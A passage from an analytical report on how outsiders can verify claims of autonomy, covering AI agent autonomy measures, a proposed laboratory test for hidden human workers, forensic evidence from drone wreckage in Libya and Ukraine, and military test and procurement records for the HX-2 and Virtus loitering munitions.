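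Duration is only a rough measure of autonomy. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating text, a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast would finish it in 18 minutes with no change in human involvement. Anthropic also counted how often its own employees intervened. Between August and December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of growing autonomy than duration is, although the developer's employees are not typical users.

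Anthropic can see less of what agents do when other firms build them on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of these agents' actions. It treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. But the true share could be higher, because Anthropic can't see the reviews that customers do later.

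Outsiders can reproduce part of this work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* applied similar measures to Claude Code activity records combined with data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The dataset is private, so other researchers can't easily check the results. Volunteers could share their own records, but like the Tesla riders who log their trips, they wouldn't be a random sample. Only Anthropic can draw a random sample from all its users, and it didn't need to ask anyone for access when it later studied about 400,000 sessions (Anthropic).

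### A test an independent laboratory could run

A laboratory could combine these signs and remove many of the innocent explanations:

1. Buy access through ordinary customers' accounts, so that the supplier can't arrange special treatment, as nate allegedly did for investors.
2. Write new tasks on the day and send them at unpredictable hours. Some should be quick for software and slow for people, such as finding every difference between two 300-page contracts.
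3. Run the tasks one at a time, then hundreds at once.
4. Route all traffic through the laboratory's own equipment, and test robots in a room that blocks radio signals.
5. Record the time, size and destination of every message, and its contents where the laboratory can read them.
6. Mix in sessions that the laboratory's own staff secretly control, and see whether analysts can pick them out. This would provide the known cases that Li lacked.

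Suppose a supplier has 50 hidden workers who need three minutes per contract. A single contract would come back in three minutes, but the last of 500 sent together would take half an hour. Returning all 500 in three minutes would require 500 workers on standby. A delay would be harder to interpret, because busy servers can also cause one. The laboratory could send half of the contracts in English and half in a language that the software handles well but few workers are likely to read. If only the second half slowed down, hidden workers would be the likelier cause.

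The laboratory could also send software agents to websites it had built. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) used such instrumented sites to identify agents, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used traffic timing, network details and browser behaviour. If the browser's identifying details changed halfway through a task, a person might have taken over. Unchanged details would be weaker evidence that nobody had, because a worker could operate the same browser remotely.

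The laboratory would compare how a robot performs with its normal connection and with none. If the robot needed a remote computer, the maker would have to bring that computer into the shielded room. Staff would choose the tasks after closing the door. The robot would have no help from a distant person on any task it then completed.

A software supplier could likewise install its agent, and the model behind it, on machines inside the laboratory. Otherwise, the laboratory could record messages only as far as the supplier's servers, where an employee could correct an answer before it came back.

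The laboratory should then compare the results from the sealed room with those from ordinary customer accounts. If an agent completed 95% of tasks through an ordinary account and 60% in the sealed room, the supplier would have to explain the gap. The agent might have lost the help of hidden workers, or it might have lost an outside service such as web search. The laboratory could test the second explanation by restoring only web search and running the tasks again.

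## Can wreckage and field reports show that a drone chose its own target?

Investigators who recover a drone can often show that nobody was steering it when it struck. It is harder to show that the drone chose its own target, because someone may have picked the spot before launch. Ukrainian experts came close to showing this for a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The UN experts who reported the most famous case, in Libya in 2020, published far less evidence.

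### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that attacks by diving into its target. A soldier can fly it by hand or let it operate autonomously, according to KPBS (2021), a US public broadcaster. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* reported that STM advertised the drone as using machine learning to classify objects so that it could select and attack targets, and said that 20 of them could work together.

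That headline came from a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the convoys and retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. It attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

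The sentence about the attacks doesn't establish which weapon carried them out. It links two kinds of weapon with "or", so the larger, remotely piloted Turkish drones flying over the same battlefield could have made all of the attacks. The sentence about programming describes how someone had set up the weapons and gives no date, place or target. It could be true even if a soldier then flew the Kargu-2 by hand.

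The Panel didn't write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, either. Its next paragraph describes drones and autonomous weapons harassing the retreating troops and defeating the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system on Haftar's side, and the sentence after that begins "These suffered significant casualties". Read literally, "these" are the Pantsirs. The Verge took the casualties to be Haftar's forces, in an analysis reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), but noted that the Panel had not outright reported any deaths caused by autonomous machines.

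Other analysts disagreed about how likely it was that the drone had been used at all. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) called its use likely, while *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, called it possible.

Some of the "autonomous weapons" may not have been Kargu-2s. The Panel's table of arms shipments to the Tripoli government's side also lists a Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radars. A Harpy would have been a natural choice against a Pantsir, which uses radar to find aircraft.

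The Panel probably gave so little detail because it was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. It listed the Kargu-2 as an illegal transfer from Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020. To prove that breach, it had to show only that the drone was in Libya, so it did not need a flight log. The UN declined to comment when the New York Times asked about the report, according to a copy of the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

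The denial by Turkey's defence-industry chief is weak evidence, because the Panel had just accused Turkey of breaking the embargo. STM's advertising is also weak evidence of autonomous attacks, because the company was trying to sell the drone. Neither Turkey nor STM appears to have published records of any attack.

### What investigators look for in a wreck

Kallenborn and Plichta described the new field of drone forensics in the *RUSI Journal*. In an essay based on that article, Kallenborn argues that investigators should concentrate on weapons that armies have already used, since Russia and Ukraine lose so many drones that wreckage is plentiful. A wreck may contain hardware, flight logs, altitude data, images and video, but most of this evidence has more than one possible explanation.

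| Found in the wreck | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Software on board could recognise objects | It tracked a target that a pilot had chosen, or helped the drone to navigate |
| No receiver for commands | Nobody could steer the drone by radio | It flew a preset route, or a pilot steered it through an optical fibre |
| Camera but no video transmitter | The pictures were for software on board | The software used them only to navigate |
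| Stored pictures of the ground | The drone could find its way without satellites | A person had chosen the exact target |
| Software trained to recognise targets | The drone could tell a tank from a tree | The software only highlighted objects for a pilot |
| Flight log | When the software locked on, and whether a command came first | The log is incomplete, or someone has altered it |

The log is the most useful evidence about a particular attack, because the other items mostly show what the drone was able to do. If the log records a lock command from a pilot and then a dive, the drone was using terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. If it records a dive with no earlier command, and the drone had no preset target, the software probably chose the target.

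Military drones are harder to investigate than commercial ones. Investigators may already have a reference copy of the software and a parts list for a common commercial model, but for a new military drone they have to work out both from the wreck. The maker may also have encrypted the data or fitted a self-destruct charge.

Investigators know most about drones that malfunctioned, which makes the best-preserved wreckage unrepresentative. A drone that finds a target and explodes leaves fragments, while one whose warhead fails to detonate may leave a readable computer.

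### How much an AI chip proves

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 98% of autonomous drones carry an AI chip, and so do 60% of other drones. (The percentages are only for illustration.)

- Finding a chip: 0.98 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6, so the odds that the drone was autonomous go up by a factor of about 1.6.
- Finding no chip: 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05, so the odds go down by a factor of 20.

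If an investigator initially thought that one in five drones on that part of the front was autonomous, finding a chip would raise the probability that a particular drone was autonomous from 20% to 29%. Finding no chip would cut it to about 1%.

This is why Kallenborn treats a missing chip as strong evidence against autonomy but a chip as inconclusive. Both findings are becoming weaker evidence, though, as the chips spread to more ordinary drones. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Kateryna Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, now has basic machine vision. If 95% of ordinary drones carried a chip, finding one would multiply the odds by only 1.03, and finding none would divide them by 2.5 instead of 20.

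The calculation also assumes that the weapon recognises its targets in pictures. The original Harpy looks for radar signals and needs no AI chip, so not finding one would not be evidence against its autonomy.

A missing receiver can be much stronger evidence of autonomy than a chip. If 90% of autonomous drones and 5% of others lack a receiver, its absence multiplies the odds of autonomy by 18, and the investigator who put the probability at 29% after finding a chip would now put it at 88%. But if the enemy launches many drones on preset routes, perhaps 45% of the non-autonomous drones also lack a receiver. Its absence then only doubles the odds, which raises the probability of autonomy from 29% to 45%.

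Even those results are probably too high, because multiplying the two ratios treats the powerful chip and the missing receiver as independent evidence. The drone's navigation method may explain both. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures needs a powerful chip but no receiver, whether or not it also picks targets.

### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published what its specialists had found in one. The agency concluded that a minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor let the drone identify and attack targets without a person, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and cameras that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars.

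Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported that the same drone also had a mobile-phone router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian phone company, a downward-pointing laser sensor, and a 128-gigabyte drive, apparently for pictures of the ground. The sensor and drive are good evidence that the drone could navigate under jamming, but they don't show who picked the target. A Russian pilot could have watched the video and steered the drone through the router, over Ukraine's phone network.

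Later wrecks were more informative. According to Bondar, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. Without a link, a pilot could not have chosen the target during the flight, but someone could have chosen it beforehand, so the software matters too. The software reportedly included a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely used program that finds objects in pictures. YOLOv5 might have been marking objects on a pilot's screen when the drone had a modem, but nobody could have seen those marks during the flight once the link was gone.

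Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. "Likely" seems about right for the later V2Us. To be more certain, an outsider would need to see the code that connects the object detector to the steering, or a log of one attack.

### Shaheds with chips and radios

The Shahed, a larger drone that Russia builds under the name Geran, shows why a missing command link does not prove that a drone chose its own target. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how the first ones that Russia launched in 2022 followed preset routes by satellite navigation and could not send anything back to an operator. Nobody steered them in flight, but people had chosen every target, so an investigator who treated the lack of a pilot as proof of autonomy would have been wrong about thousands of them.

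In June 2025 Ukraine shot down a new version of the Shahed drone, the MS001, over Sumy Oblast. Ukrainian specialists found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin chip inside. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports the agency's view that the drone could recognise and strike preset kinds of target. The drone also had a radio modem and equipment for sending video, telemetry or group commands, which gave a person more ways to control it even though the chip made it look more autonomous.

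The agency's own database entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the part as a "Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit", names its maker and includes a request to readers for information about how Russia got it. These details are useful for enforcing sanctions, but they provide no evidence about what software the computer was running.

Since then, Russia has given people more control over these drones. In the summer of 2025 it began fitting radios that pass signals from one drone to the next, and by early 2026 all series of Gerans were using them, according to CSIS. An operator could watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. In July 2026, a year after the agency found the chip, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said that full AI control of Shaheds was "only a matter of time" (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones,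 Shahed integration next* (2026)).

In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported the same processor in the S-71M, a new Russian cruise missile, and by November Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) counted several types of strike weapon with it. The more types of weapon carry the chip, the less its presence shows that any particular one picks its own targets.

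### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Ukrainian experts and officers said that once the drone was close, it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

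The pilot of an ordinary Molniya picks an object on the screen, and the software then follows that object by its contrast and movement, even if jamming cuts the link. The software doesn't need to identify the object. Ukrainian officials think the software in the new version found the object as well as following it.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the officials' reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Each drone contained a Jetson Orin computer. The officials also said that the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could see its pictures of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of target it was trained to attack.

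The evidence that matters most for whether the drone chose its own target is also the hardest for outsiders to verify. The reporters saw the remains of two other drones from the attacks and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed from the photographs were Jetson Orins. But Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, and only the Ukrainian side has described the code.

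Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians, and that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The list of targets in the code seems much better proof, because Russia had been putting the same module in human-piloted weapons for at least a year.

The drone also hit a building first, so nobody saw it dive at a tank, which could have been helpful evidence. Even a direct hit would have been ambiguous, because a propane tank does not move and a Russian officer could have programmed in its position from a satellite photograph. It would be much more convincing if drones picked out the tanks at several stations with different layouts after receiving only the position of each station.

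If the Ukrainian account is right, Russian operators chose the petrol station and the drone chose what to hit there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". An official in Moscow could argue on that basis that a person had selected the target, at least if selecting a target can mean selecting a group of objects. The phrase "guided entirely by AI" in Kramer's headline fits the last part of the flight better than the whole attack.

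An independent laboratory could test much of this with a copy of the data. It could load the recovered software onto its own Jetson Orin, play it video of petrol stations, car parks and empty fields, and record what it tried to attack. This would show what the drone could do, but the laboratory would also need the drone's log or saved video to learn what it did on 6 July.

### Speed, numbers and jamming

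Soldiers who see a drone attack but never recover it have to judge by its behaviour. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person. A pilot needs at least a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, plus the delay on the radio link, so if a drone swerves after a turning lorry within a twentieth of a second, software is steering it. But terminal guidance also reacts this fast, after a pilot has chosen the lorry. A fast reaction is evidence that the drone chose its own target only if it is measured from the moment a new target appears, which an observer on the ground can rarely time.

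Slow or clumsy flying can suggest that a human was in control. The Lancet, a Russian drone made by ZALA Aero, has terminal guidance and has reportedly hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that its manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Yet a Lancet operator described switching on an AI feature called "Ira", which takes over in the final approach. Both accounts may be accurate, because the operator can decide when to switch the feature on.

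A large number of drones attacking one target is evidence against individual piloting, because an attacker is unlikely to have hundreds of pilots to steer hundreds of drones. But as Kallenborn points out, preset routes can also send that many drones to one target. Stronger evidence of autonomy is drones changing their plan together when something unexpected happens.

Bondar reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group made its own decision. But seven pilots could have flown the drones, and the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, which can carry a pilot's commands. The circling may also have another explanation, since Gerans have flown in circles to relay an operator's commands deeper into Ukraine. An observer would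 also need to know the original plan to be sure that the drones had left it.

The V2Us had markings on their wings that might have let them recognise each other by camera. Bondar rightly calls this interpretation "inferential". Camera recognition would explain how the drones stayed together without radio, but it wouldn't show whether a drone or a person chose the target.

Drones that keep going under jamming impress soldiers more than any of this. When Ukraine shot down one of the new Molniyas, a regional official announced that electronic warfare could not stop it (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026)). Resistance to jamming shows that a drone did not need a radio link at that moment. At least four kinds of drone can manage that without choosing a target:

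- A drone on an optical fibre has a pilot but no radio signal to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes both armies turning to fibre in 2024 and early 2025, when they had trouble with machine learning.
- A drone with terminal guidance can finish the attack if the jamming starts after the pilot has locked on.
- A drone on a preset route never needed commands. It may still need satellites, and Russia has fitted Gerans with as many as 16 antenna elements to resist interference with those signals.
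- A drone in a radio network can receive commands by another path when one link fails.

Radio silence is somewhat better evidence. A pilot who steers by video needs the drone to transmit pictures, so six drones that transmit nothing almost certainly have no live pilots, unless they send video through fibre-optic cables. They could still receive a simple command such as "turn back", because a drone can receive without transmitting. Investigators can check the wreckage for a spool of fibre and a receiver.

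The most persuasive sighting would combine several of these signs, such as a radio-silent drone with no fibre hitting a moving lorry that had arrived after the launch. Nobody could have programmed the lorry's position beforehand or picked the lorry out on the drone's video. A strike on a building or a gas storage tank can't provide that evidence, because the target's position could have been programmed before the launch.

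### Who examines the drones, and what they publish

Nearly all of these findings come from Ukraine's government or from people to whom it gave access. They may still be accurate, and the photographs of the Nvidia modules were easy to confirm. But Ukraine chooses which wrecks to show, and it wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia. An autonomous drone with an American computer in it supports that case better than an ordinary drone would. Russia also has reason to be selective, by publishing video of its successful strikes and withholding evidence of its failures.

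Independent examiners of drone wreckage mostly study where the components came from. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, examined downed Russian drones and found signs that Russia was adopting "A.I.-enhanced weapons", according to *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of a press feature. That phrase could cover terminal guidance as well as target choice. The firm is known for tracing components, and it does not appear to have published a finding that any drone chose its own target. Bondar's report also focuses on origin, sorting 705 AI-related components from Russian drones by the maker's country. American firms supplied 57% of the processors.

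News reports can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2022 WIRED reported that a Russian drone called the KUB-BLA, which could supposedly identify targets with AI, had appeared in Ukraine. The article warned that it was unclear whether anyone had used it that way, but other outlets repeated the story without the warning. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* traced the claim about AI to two press releases from the Kalashnikov group. One of them, about image recognition for uncrewed aircraft, did not mention the KUB-BLA.

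Ukraine has been less open about its own drones. Officially it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his job as defence minister, told the New York Times in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea. The official position may be technically correct, since an army can test a weapon without fielding it. Fedorov's statement is more informative because it fits poorly with a policy he had recently been responsible for.

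A month earlier, a Ukrainian drone maker had made a stronger claim, which Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays from a New Scientist report. The company said that two years before, ten of its quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and had killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, machines chose to attack people well before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The company sells drones, so it had something to gain from the claim. No wreckage or log from the mission seems to be public, and any remains are probably in Russian hands, since the quadcopters were flying towards Russian positions.

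## What do armies learn from tests before they buy, and how much do outsiders see?

An army choosing a drone can learn much more than someone examining a wreck, because it can fly the same model dozens of times and record what the operator and the drone each did. Armies rarely publish those records. For the two attack drones that Germany tested in 2025 and 2026, the public has several hit counts, mostly from leaks or people promoting the drones, but no record of what the operators did.

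### From the maker's demonstration to the legal review

A new weapon usually goes through four kinds of check, which can overlap.

| Check | Who controls the weapon | What the army learns | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's demonstration | The maker's staff | It can work at least once | A video and a press release |
| Developmental test | Engineers from the maker and the army | Whether it meets its technical specification | Very little |
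| Operational test | Ordinary soldiers | Whether it is useful in realistic conditions | A summary or a leak |
| Legal review | Nobody; lawyers study the test results | Whether soldiers can use it lawfully | Usually nothing |

The campaign group POGO stresses the difference between testing whether a system meets its specification and testing whether soldiers can use it. A drone can meet its specification for range and speed and still be useless if tired soldiers can't launch it from its catapult.

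States are legally required to review new weapons. For a conventional weapon, the review would normally record its range, effects and failure rate. Massingham and McKenzie argue in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that a review of an autonomous weapon should also cover its training data, how predictable it is and any sign that it continues to learn. They want armies to document who received this information, so that investigators can later establish what a commander knew about the weapon. Journalists would also find this file useful, but they are unlikely to get it.

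### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense requires hardware and software checks and realistic trials for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Directive's policy statement doesn't specify a number of trials or a pass rate. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, noticed that the 2023 text also softened the requirement, from tests that "ensure" the weapon would work as intended to tests that "provide sufficient confidence" that it would.

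Senior officials must also review and approve autonomous weapons before formal development, with some exceptions, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) says that officials can waive this review for "urgent military need", and that in 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. A maker can probably avoid the review by having an operator confirm each target, since the weapon would then count as semi-autonomous. Whether a weapon gets this review therefore depends on whether it is classified as autonomous, which is what an outsider would want the review to check.

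The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) explains that US legal reviewers ask whether a system behaves predictably "in some or all circumstances", so they might approve a weapon for the open sea but not for a city. The software in older weapons stayed fixed once soldiers received them. Software that learns, or that the maker updates remotely, needs far more test data, and an update can make the old records obsolete.

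### Why a hit doesn't establish autonomy

A drone that hits a tank on a firing range does the same damage however much of the attack its software handled. A pilot may have steered it by video all the way, picked out the tank and let the software follow it, or approved the strike after the software found the tank. The software may also have done everything alone.

A miss is just as hard to interpret, because if the battery fails, the software may never be tested.

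To test autonomy, an army would first have to write down the task, such as "find a tank in this square kilometre and attack it with no human input after launch". Range staff would place the target vehicles after the maker had handed over the drones, so that nobody could load the positions beforehand. They would add inflatable decoys and civilian lorries, and leave some areas with no valid target, where the drone would pass only if it attacked nothing.

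The staff would then jam or cut the radio link. The timing matters a great deal:

- If they cut it after a pilot has locked onto the tank, a hit is evidence of terminal guidance.
- If they cut it before the tank comes into view, a hit is evidence that the software found the tank and chose to attack it.

Ordinary soldiers would launch the drones, and the maker's employees would stay away from the controls and the network. A recorder that the maker doesn't own would log every human input, including each press of an "approve" button and the mission file loaded before launch. The army should also fly some missions with the software switched off. If pilots hit 17 targets out of 17 without it, the army would learn very little about the software from a perfect score with it on.

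### How many launches are enough

An army can calculate how many test launches it needs with the same arithmetic used for the 170 Tesla rides. To show with 95% confidence that a drone is at least 90% reliable, it needs 29 launches without a failure, because a drone that is only 90% reliable would succeed in all 29 about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). If any launch fails, the army needs more than 29.

| Failures | Launches needed to show 90% reliability | Launches needed to show 95% reliability |
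|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

Good weapons often fail this test. A drone that works 98% of the time would get through 29 launches without a failure only 56% of the time. If the army planned 46 launches and allowed one failure, the same drone would pass about 77% of the time. The army has to set the plan beforehand, though, because a maker who can keep adding launches and stop when the score looks good will often pass.

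Each claim needs its own test launches under each set of conditions. To show 90% reliability by day and by night, with and without jamming, an army would need 29 successes in each of the four combinations, or 116 in total. Germany's first planned order works out at roughly €63,000 per HX-2, including ground equipment and support. At that price, 116 drones would cost about €7.3 million, less than 3% of the order.

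### The HX-2 and Virtus trials

Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone with a range of up to 100 km. Its Berlin competitor Stark makes the Virtus, which takes off vertically. Both are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area before diving onto a target.

In October 2025 the British Army tried both drones in Kenya, in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, reports 15 HX-2 launches, the first by Helsing's staff and the rest by soldiers from a Scottish battalion. It was good that soldiers did most of the launches, but Molinelli doesn't give the number of hits. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* adds that the soldiers worked for 18 days without direct support from the developer. Its source was a Helsing employee who had worked alongside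 them, so Helsing staff may still have been present during that time.

Stark brought four drones to Kenya and launched two, and both missed by a wide margin, according to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*. In a German trial near Munster the same month, Stark's Virtus missed twice more. One drone landed over 150 metres from its target, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025), which cites the Financial Times.

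Stark replied that it had crashed "hundreds of times" and that this was how it developed its products. A spokesperson also said that the exercises were experimental and that more than a dozen missions in Kenya had been successful, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. That count is hard to reconcile with two launches, unless Stark was including flights that didn't end in a strike.

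The HX-2 reportedly scored 17 out of 17 that month, but it isn't clear where. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) places the result at Munster, while The Jerusalem Post mentions the 17 hits in its account of the Kenyan exercise. If Molinelli's count of 15 launches is right, the 17 hits can't all have happened in Kenya.

Results from the front in Ukraine were much worse. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reposts a Politico article about internal German defence ministry data, in which the HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments. According to the data, technical problems such as unstable video caused most of the failures, not Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reports that the camera had no zoom, so operators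 had to fly the drone dangerously close to a target to identify it.

In the spring of 2026, the US Army tested the HX-2 drone in Lithuania. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights, with the drone's own software tracking targets under jamming. A Helsing representative told UNITED24 Media that the trial was a success.

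| Trial | Launches | Hits | True hit rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HX-2, Kenya, October 2025 | 15 | Not published | Unknown |
| HX-2, probably Munster, October 2025 | 17 | 17 | At least 84% |
| Virtus, Kenya and Munster, October 2025 | 4 | 0 | At most 53% |
| HX-2, Ukraine, reported early 2026 | 14 deployments | 5 | 13% to 65% |
| HX-2, Lithuania, spring 2026 | 17 | 15 | At least 67% |

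None of these trials had enough launches to show 90% reliability, even if every launch was independent. Helsing made a similar point about the Ukrainian data, calling any conclusions from so few flights "unreliable". Helsing is right that 14 deployments can't establish the drone's hit rate, but they can rule out a very high one. If the HX-2 had hit 90% of the time in those conditions, and the flights were independent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 would have been roughly one in 800,000. The flights were probably not independent, because a bad batch or a week of fog could have spoiled several of them, but a rate near 100% at the front would still not be believable.

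Helsing (2026) described hit rates of "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Those rates could be true, because a test range has no enemy and the crews can wait for good weather.

### The missing software

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation dated November 2025. Kyiv Post recounts that both Helsing drone models for Ukraine were supposed to have AI for mid-flight guidance, terminal guidance and visual target acquisition, but that, according to the presentation, they had none of the necessary components. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports instead that only some of the AI components were missing. According to the presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s could launch in one unit's frontline tests. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*.

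Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high launch-failure rate, and said it didn't know of the presentation. The ministry's spokeswoman said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. The document is still fairly good evidence, because the German government was paying for the drones and had no obvious reason to invent faults in them.

If the functions were missing, a pilot had to find the target and steer the drone onto it, so any hits would have been real but made by remote control. Someone who knew only the hit rate could not have discovered this, and a higher rate would have made it more tempting to believe the drones were autonomous.

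Later HX-2s do seem to have had the software. In July 2026, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* described a crew near Pokrovsk whose drone could identify targets by itself. Once the pilot confirmed the software's choice, the drone flew on autonomously. The commander said that the drone couldn't tell whether a target was already destroyed and that it was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The second claim doesn't necessarily contradict the result in Lithuania, because the Russians may jam harder or on different frequencies.

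So the name "HX-2" has covered drones with quite different abilities, much as "Presto Voice" covered three systems. Politico could not establish whether Germany was buying the version that had flown in Ukraine, and Helsing cited confidentiality clauses when asked. Accounts of the operator's role also differ. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that Helsing sees the operator as "on the loop", while Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* says a person is in the loop for every strike decision. The crew in DW's account worked with a person in the loop. A log of human inputs from any one trial would show which description fitted that trial.

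DW's visit also shows that a hit rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The motor failed to start, the drone took off on a second try, and the crew then abandoned the mission because of cloud. On the next outing, without the reporter, they hit a truck. That could be one hit in one completed attack, one in two missions or one in three attempted launches. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* relays a more recent claim from Ukrainian state media of a hit rate of about 80%, which counts only drones that launched. At that rate, soldiers would get 40 hits from 100 drones if half of the 100 failed to launch.

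### What Germany bought

Janes reported that German soldiers began testing loitering munitions in 2025 under contracts that let them try the drones before the army's leadership decided on a larger purchase. In December, Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior general, said that the HX-2 and the Virtus had both destroyed their targets more than 90% of the time in recent tests, which he considered good enough to start buying. The army also released video of an attack on a truck-sized target.

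Breuer gave a percentage but not the number of launches. A hit rate above 90% could mean two hits in two launches, but if the Virtus missed even once, it would need at least 11 launches to reach that rate. The drone had missed all four of its reported shots in October. A weapon with a true hit rate of 90% would miss four in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so Stark had probably fixed something, or the December tests were easier.

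On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved €540 million for about 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the committee capped spending at €1 billion per maker and required a new vote before each further order.

In August and November the drones attacked hard targets with live warheads at Meppen, the German forces' main munitions test centre. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) carries the army's announcement that both had passed. It says that the test covered the approach to the target and the warhead's effect, and that the munitions attack after a decision by the operator, but it doesn't give the number of shots. The announcement puts the tests in mid-November, but hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne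 mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) dates the Virtus campaign to late August.

An army needs to know that the warhead works and that the drone can deliver it, however the drone finds its target. These tests could establish both, but they were not meant to measure autonomy.

Germany has not yet bought the drones in bulk. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the firm orders cover only munitions for testing, because parliament won't allow mass purchases until each drone has passed the whole programme. In *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, Höller (2026) expected the first deliveries for training by the end of December. Denmark is moving faster with the Virtus. A Danish reconnaissance regiment had trained its first operators by early December,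 according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

### A US drone wingman

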